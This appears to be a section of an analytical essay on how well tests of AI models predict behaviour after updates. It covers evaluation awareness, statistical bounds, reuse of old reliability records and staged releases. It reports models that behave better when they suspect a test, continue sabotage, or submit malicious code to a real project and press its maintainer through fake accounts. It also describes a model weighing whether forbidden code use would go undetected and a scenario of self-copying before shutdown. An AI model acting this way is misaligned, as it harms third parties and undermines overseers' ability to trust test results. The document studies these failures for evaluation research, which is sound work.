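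In later tests, UK AISI found almost no such refusals from Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7. In a different test, Mythos Preview actively continued a sabotage attempt 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. Because these results come from different models, we can't tell whether training away the refusals had any effect on sabotage.

There is also a possible soft failure. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in simulated hacking challenges run before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI still released the model. However, UK AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to block this kind of activity, and a software team would hesitate to count a failure that occurred with a program's main safety check turned off.

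Even with complete records, it would take a long time to find out whether early failures predict later ones. A study would need about 1,500 releases with an early failure and 1,500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one estimated for GitHub (15% against 18.8%). One company making twenty updates a year would take 150 years to produce those 3,000 releases.

Misbehaviour rates would give more information per release than a pass or fail result. A developer could run both a rejected candidate and its repaired successor through the same deployment simulation, then see which kinds of misbehaviour returned after release. The simulation would also estimate how often the rejected candidate would fail in ordinary use, which researchers can't do for an unmerged pull request.

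### How easily a model recognises a test

Ordinary code almost never behaves differently because somebody is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the famous exception. Engineers deliberately wrote their software to detect an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. But an AI model may learn to detect tests without anybody intending it.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness, which includes both recognising a test and reasoning about being in one. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

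- a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete conversation and judged whether it was real use or a test
- a monitor looked for places where the model's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of its conduct
- another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how people would oversee or check its work.

| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
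|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of each traditional evaluation as tests. The clues were mostly obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The false alarms in real use came largely from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork, so some of those conversations did resemble tests.

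An example from OpenAI shows how reasoning about oversight can affect what a model does. The instructions told the model not to run code to help with its intermediate calculations. The model considered whether it could do so undetected, realised that its code would be visible, and decided to obey. A test in which the code was visible would have recorded obedience, but it couldn't have shown what the model would do if it believed nobody was looking.

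### Why recognition doesn't prove that behaviour changed

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.2% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies every conversation in a traditional evaluation as a test, the evaluation gives a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%. In real use, where it wrongly classifies 5.38% of conversations as tests, the rate is 1.90%, more than nine times as high. Deployment simulation gives 1.91%, almost the same as the rate in real use.

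If the model instead misbehaves in 2% of conversations whether or not it suspects a test, all three methods give 2% and the traditional evaluation is accurate. The model recognises nearly 100% of tests in both examples, so a developer can't tell from the recognition rate whether the test result is wrong, but does have one less reason to trust it.

The detector also had an easier job than a model in the middle of a task, because it saw the whole conversation afresh and was asked directly whether the conversation was a test. Its answers therefore indicate what GPT-5.2 could work out when asked, not whether it was considering this during the task. Recognition also matters more for some tests than for others. A model that recognises a maths competition would normally still try to solve the problems, but one that recognises a test of whether it will cheat may have a reason not to.

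Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues report that when GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned evaluation or oversight, that consideration was more likely to influence the model's decisions in alignment evaluations than in simulated deployment. But this finding relies on judging a model's motives from its written reasoning, which may be incomplete. A better experiment would give a model the same task with and without the clues that reveal a test, and compare its behaviour.

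Developers acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

### Beam's comparison with ordinary conversations

Reflection used a similar but less demanding check on Beam. It used a monitor based on another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to find remarks in Beam's reasoning and final replies such as a statement that Beam was in a testing environment. Reflection then compared the rate of these remarks in its safety tests with the rate in replies to what it calls deployment prompts, which came from the old public conversations in WildChat, not from Beam's own users.

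In most of the safety tests, Beam mentioned tests about as often as in its replies to the WildChat prompts, and much less often than Inkling 1T, the other model in the comparison. It mentioned them more often in jailbreak tests, in which someone tries to persuade a model to ignore its safeguards. Beam sometimes stated there that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which Reflection thinks may help the model resist. The higher rate may not be a bad sign, because noticing an attack is different from noticing a test.

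The result is mildly reassuring about how realistic the tests were. It is much weaker evidence than a low score from a detector like OpenAI's would be, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in only 1.2% of the reward-hacking tests, though the detector identified every one as a test. Reflection itself warns that a model's silence doesn't show it is unaware of being tested.

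Reflection also discarded any simulated run in which the judge thought Beam had noticed it was being tested. This removes the obvious cases, but any runs in which Beam noticed without showing it remain in the data.

A model can also get a good score because it didn't detect a reason to break the rule. In one scenario, a model could finish its job only by copying itself elsewhere before it was shut down. Several of the models that Reflection compared with Beam scored zero violations because they didn't detect that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

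To avoid artificial scenarios, Reflection and the testing company Andon Labs have Beam run a vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection's New York office. Beam sets prices, finds suppliers and arranges deliveries, while Andon Labs enforces spending caps and has a person approve bank transfers. Running one small business is a narrow test of conduct, but because the job is real, it has far fewer features that Beam could identify as fake.

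### The UK incident and its two explanations

UK AISI's hacking challenge in July 2026 is a useful example because researchers later repeated it with newer models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tested under permissive conditions, with internet access allowed and some safety filters off. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project, then used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

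In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
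| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be difficult. Its score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because it might go further if an attack were easier.

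Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did far better than Mythos 5. They were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Better training may have made the newer models less willing to attack, or they may have held back because they thought they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

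Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it suspected a test, and otherwise attacked in 60% of runs, like Mythos 5. For test awareness alone to explain its 0.3% attack rate, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. That is possible, since GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every traditional test when asked. But if Mythos 5.1 suspected a test less often, it must also have become less likely to attack when it didn't suspect one.

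Another experiment suggests that the low scores don't predict behavior even in a very similar situation. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the original task at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, with simulated responses in place of the real internet. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which had almost never attacked in the 100 challenges, now attacked frequently, as did GPT-5.5. The models had inherited a plan already well advanced, which may have made them more likely to continue. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked, and the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

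In the same experiment, models' answers did not match their actions. The researchers added facts to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the challenge. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Mythos 5 would have scored well on an evaluation that tested only its judgments of right and wrong.

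A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use if it treats the situation as simulated, because attacking imaginary people would do no harm. GPT-6 Astra described the responses from its tools as fabricated in 89% of the simulated challenges, so its figure of 32% is hard to interpret. Its attacks were still outside its instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. During the original incident, Mythos 5 also described the real people it was targeting as simulated.

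## How much test evidence carries over to the next version

Even a realistic test that the model doesn't recognise as a test gives only limited evidence about a model update. Serious failures can be too rare to appear in the test, and the developer may soon replace the model.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and a developer tests n conversations picked at random from real use. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the test would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures, so statisticians treat 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate when a test finds none.

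For 100,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3 failures per 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll give the same figure for their WildChat sample of that size. At that rate, a model that handled 100 million conversations a day would fail 3,000 times a day.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 100,000 conversations | Chance of no failures in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | almost 0 |
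| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 90% |

A developer would need to test about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10 million.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the remaining doubt now concerns the test setup and the mechanism that judges the results.

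The bound also assumes that the conversations are independent. If the 100,000 conversations consist of 10,000 groups of near-copies, they may count as only about 10,000 tests, which would raise the bound to 3 in 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives bounds for failure-free testing that don't need this assumption.

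Engineers faced the same problem with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who starts with no view about a program's failure rate. After seeing it run for t hours without failing, the observer should put the chance of another s hours without failure at t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%.

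Aviation rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. To be even 50% confident that a program will run for a billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that such confidence has to come mostly from well-founded beliefs held before the test, and that good engineering practice rarely justifies beliefs that strong.

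Comparing two versions can take even more data than setting a bound. For a standard two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of conversations needed from each version is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Distinguishing a rate of 10 failures per 100,000 conversations from a rate of 15 takes roughly 780,000 conversations per version, enough to produce about 78 failures in one and 117 in the other. Distinguishing 10 from 30 takes only about 78,000. With 200,000 conversations per version, roughly what Williams and colleagues had for each of OpenAI's three earlier models, a developer could reliably detect an increase from 10 only if the rate reached about 21.

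### Whether version 1's record counts for version 2

A developer could avoid a lot of testing by counting the old version's record towards the new one. But IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics and software, accepts evidence from past use only for an identical system in identical conditions, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They think this rule throws away useful evidence, because small changes seldom make a reliable system much worse. It is hard, though, to decide how much less weight the old record should get after a change.

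Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work this out for a new system that its assessor thinks is probably better than the old one. They assume that:

- both versions do the same job in the same conditions
- each version has a fixed chance of failing on a randomly chosen task
- the tests are independent and resemble real use
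- the assessor can state a confidence that version 1's failure rate is below some level, and a confidence that version 2 is no worse.

The assessor doesn't have to specify anything else. The method uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with those two statements gives version 2 the highest expected failure rate after its tests. Littlewood and colleagues call this conservative Bayesian inference.

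Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that version 1 fails at most 1 task in 1,000, and 90% confident that version 2 is no worse. In the worst case, the 1% and 10% doubts don't overlap, so there is an 11% chance that version 2 fails every task and an 89% chance that it fails 1 in 1,000. Its expected failure rate is then 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001, or about 11.1%. This figure falls quickly as version 2 passes tests of its own.

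| Clean tests of version 2 | Worst-case expected failure rate, 90% confident it is no worse | The same, 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.513% | 0.171% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% |

Ten clean tests of version 2 remove most of the pessimism, because a version that always failed couldn't pass them. But no number of clean tests brings the figure below 0.1%. The assessor has claimed only that version 1's failure rate is probably no higher than 0.1% and that version 2's is probably no worse, so both could be exactly 0.1%. After 10,000 clean tests of version 2, the old record no longer helps, because those tests alone give a 95% upper bound of 0.03%.

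The assessor can avoid this limit by making a stronger claim about version 1. In the 90% case, if the assessor is also 50% confident that version 1 has no faults, the figure after 10,000 clean tests falls to 0.0037%. That confidence might be reasonable for a small program that shuts down a reactor, but not for a chatbot.

Littlewood and colleagues show that even if an assessor is certain that version 2 is no worse than version 1, it is too optimistic to start from version 1's estimated failure rate, with all its uncertainty, and update it with version 2's test results. In one of their examples, version 1 has an expected failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. After 10,000 clean tests of version 2, this method gives about 8 failures per 100,000, but the worst case is about 14 per 100,000. After 100,000 clean tests, the figures are 0.9 and 2.6 per 100,000.

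An improvement may only turn a terrible system, which the tests would probably have caught, into a mediocre one that has a fair chance of passing.

A developer would struggle to defend even 90% confidence that an updated AI model is no worse on any kind of misbehaviour. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, for example, some kinds became more common and others rarer. The developer would therefore need a separate confidence level for each kind.

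A record that combines different kinds of failure can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can stop a self-driving car's planned action. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They show that if a log doesn't distinguish these failures, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Similarly, two versions of a chatbot could both have 20 failures per 100,000, even if the old version's failures were asking needless questions and the new version's were helping with violence.

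### When an old record helps most

The old version's record is most useful when the change almost certainly can't introduce new failures. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of adding an independent monitor that can stop an unsafe action. The new system should then fail only where the old one would have failed too. A filter that blocks harmful replies from an otherwise unchanged model is similar, as long as users don't change their requests to get around it. Further training gives no such guarantee, because it can change any of the model's replies.

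Suppose an assessor has confidence φ that the change made things no worse, whatever version 1's true failure rate was. If version 1 has run without failure for an unlimited time and version 2 has passed n tests, the assessor's confidence that version 2 meets a required failure rate r is at least:

φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − r)^n]

Here ε is a stricter failure rate that the developers were aiming for. If φ is 95%, r is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000, confidence in version 2 is 95% with no new tests, 98% after 10,000 failure-free tests and 99.6% after 30,000. So before any new tests, even an unlimited failure-free record for version 1 guarantees no more confidence in version 2 than the assessor has in the change itself.

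With weaker assumptions, more favorable evidence about version 1 can even reduce confidence in version 2. Suppose the assessor knows only that systems built the new way are usually no worse than systems built the old way. An exceptionally long clean record may then mean that version 1 was unusually good for its kind, so version 2 is less likely to match it.

An old record can also mislead when the software stays the same but the conditions change. Littlewood and colleagues mention that engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance equipment in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding. Similarly, a new tool or a new group of users can make a model's earlier evaluations misleading even if its weights are unchanged.

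### How small risks add up

Suppose each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious regression that the tests miss. Over 12 independent updates, the chance of at least one such regression is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. To keep the risk over all 12 updates to 5%, the developer would have to reduce the risk per update to about 0.43%.

A good track record can't easily establish a risk that low. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer started with no view about its success rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 updates without a serious regression, about a year's worth at one AI company, that chance is 21/22. The risk for the next update is still about 4.5%, close to the 5% in the example.

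The 46% also depends on the updates being independent. If every update has the same unknown risk, and 20 have gone well, the chance of at least one serious regression in the next 12 is 36%, which is lower because the clean run is some evidence that the developer's process is good. But if the process misses a certain kind of regression, several updates may have it.

Engineers in conventional fields often build trust through small improvements, keeping each new version in use long enough to collect a convincing record. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works as well for complex software, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Some large systems eventually stopped becoming more reliable because the next repair was as likely to do harm as good.

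Successive repairs also bring diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first. In one command-and-control system, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold while total testing time grew almost 12-fold. AI developers who replace a model every few weeks seldom leave one in use long enough to find its rarest failures.

### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

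In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that don't appear in a test. Because a model's answers vary, a request for instructions to make a poison gas may fail in every test and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. They call this chance the elicitation probability and estimate it for each request from the model's own word probabilities or by sampling many replies.

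They then look at how this probability rises among the most dangerous requests. If p is the elicitation probability of the most dangerous request expected in a set, then in their model −ln p falls by roughly the same factor each time the set grows tenfold. In the invented example below, a developer measures the first two rows and extrapolates the other three.

| Number of requests | −ln p | Chance that the most dangerous request succeeds |
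|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten most dangerous requests in the test. They tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

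A factor of ten is a wide margin for judging whether an update made things slightly worse. A forecast with that margin is more useful for noticing that a danger absent from a small test will probably appear in wide use. In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and looked for a key word from the dangerous instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

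They also tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. In these tests, they varied the system prompt and asked the model multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does with real tools.

The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source. Attackers break this assumption when they adapt to a new model, and so do ordinary users when they find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues didn't test such shifts, and they checked their forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the number of requests in the test. Forecasting for billions of requests would mean extrapolating much further.

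A developer can reuse the old requests to test a new version but has to measure their elicitation probabilities again. This still takes far less work than testing millions of requests, so it may be one of the better ways to learn more from a short test period.

### How rules treat an updated model

Regulators in other industries often allow a product to be judged by comparison with an existing one. Littlewood and colleagues cite US rules that allow some medical devices a simpler approval process if they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law, which requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before.

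The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has a similar rule for the most advanced models. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but has to decide this separately for each major risk. Three conditions apply:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm
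- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk
- the developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk.

The reference model must either have passed a full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the code was published. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

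If the new model meets these conditions for a risk, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluation of that risk. If it meets them for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the report updates the code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models. The developer still has to assess the new model before release.

The report on a model already on the market does not need updating until the developer has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools or a serious incident can provide such grounds. If the developer deliberately makes a change that undermines the justification, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

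These conditions are sensible, but the benchmark test is better at detecting new abilities than worse behavior. An updated model could score the same on biology questions as the previous version but be more likely to help someone misuse the answers. The third condition covers changes in a model's tendencies, but only those the developer knows about.

Small changes can also build up if the developer compares each new version only with the one before it. If each of 12 updates raises a risk by 5%, too little to notice in most tests, the total increase is about 80%. Also comparing each version with one fixed older model would make the increase easier to spot.

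The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses more narrowly on abilities that could cause severe harm. It covers every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers a smaller update only if the model's abilities rise unexpectedly or a change in how OpenAI offers the model means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Those rules probably would not have required a new assessment of the flattering GPT-4o update, because flattery isn't one of the dangerous abilities the framework tracks.

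### What a release to 1% of users can reveal

Releasing an update to 1% of users provides far more conversations than most tests do. If a model handles 100 million conversations a day, 1% of users would have a million of them.

| Failure rate | Expected failures in a week at 1% | Chance of at least one | Expected failures in a week at full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 70 | almost 100% | 7,000 |
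| 1 in 10 million | 0.7 | 50% | 70 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.007 | 0.7% | 0.7 |

In less than a day, the developer would have the 780,000 conversations needed to distinguish a rate of 10 failures per 100,000 from a rate of 15. If it picks the 1% at random and measures the old version over the same period, changes in what people ask affect both versions equally. A simulation based on last month's conversations doesn't have this advantage.

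But the developer has to measure the right thing, and OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update didn't. A trial limited to selected organisations can also miss problems that affect the general public.

Researchers have studied staged release most carefully for self-driving cars. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) note that human drivers in the US cause about one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars are no worse than human drivers. If the developer already had good grounds for 90% confidence that its cars were 100 times safer, 69 million miles would be enough.

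Even that is expensive, so Bishop and colleagues ask how much further the cars can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. They call this distance the confidence horizon. Each accident-free mile extends it, but a larger fleet covers it sooner. The developer can therefore control the risk by choosing how fast the fleet grows.

Moving a chatbot straight from 1% of users to all of them is a very large step because full release brings 100 times as many conversations. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no prior view, a week without failures at 1% implies only a 1% chance of a week without failures at full release, compared with a 33% chance at 2%. Good evidence from earlier tests would justify more confidence, but the developer should still expect new kinds of failure as it expands the release.

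Releasing an updated model to 1% of users first may be an acceptable way to find failures that the developer can notice and reverse, such as bad code or invented facts. A week at 1% exposes a hundredth as many people as a week at full release, and the developer can restore the old version if something goes wrong.

A staged release comes too late to prevent harms that a single failure can cause. Withdrawing the model doesn't take back working instructions for a biological weapon that one user has already received, or undo an attack that an AI agent has made on someone else's computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so it can't test the release on 1% of users first. For these harms, the developer needs strong evidence before anyone outside gets access.

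Short trials can miss harms that develop slowly. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, may take months to appear, long after a one-week trial would end. Frequent updates make longer trials difficult, because a new version may come out before even a two-week trial has finished.
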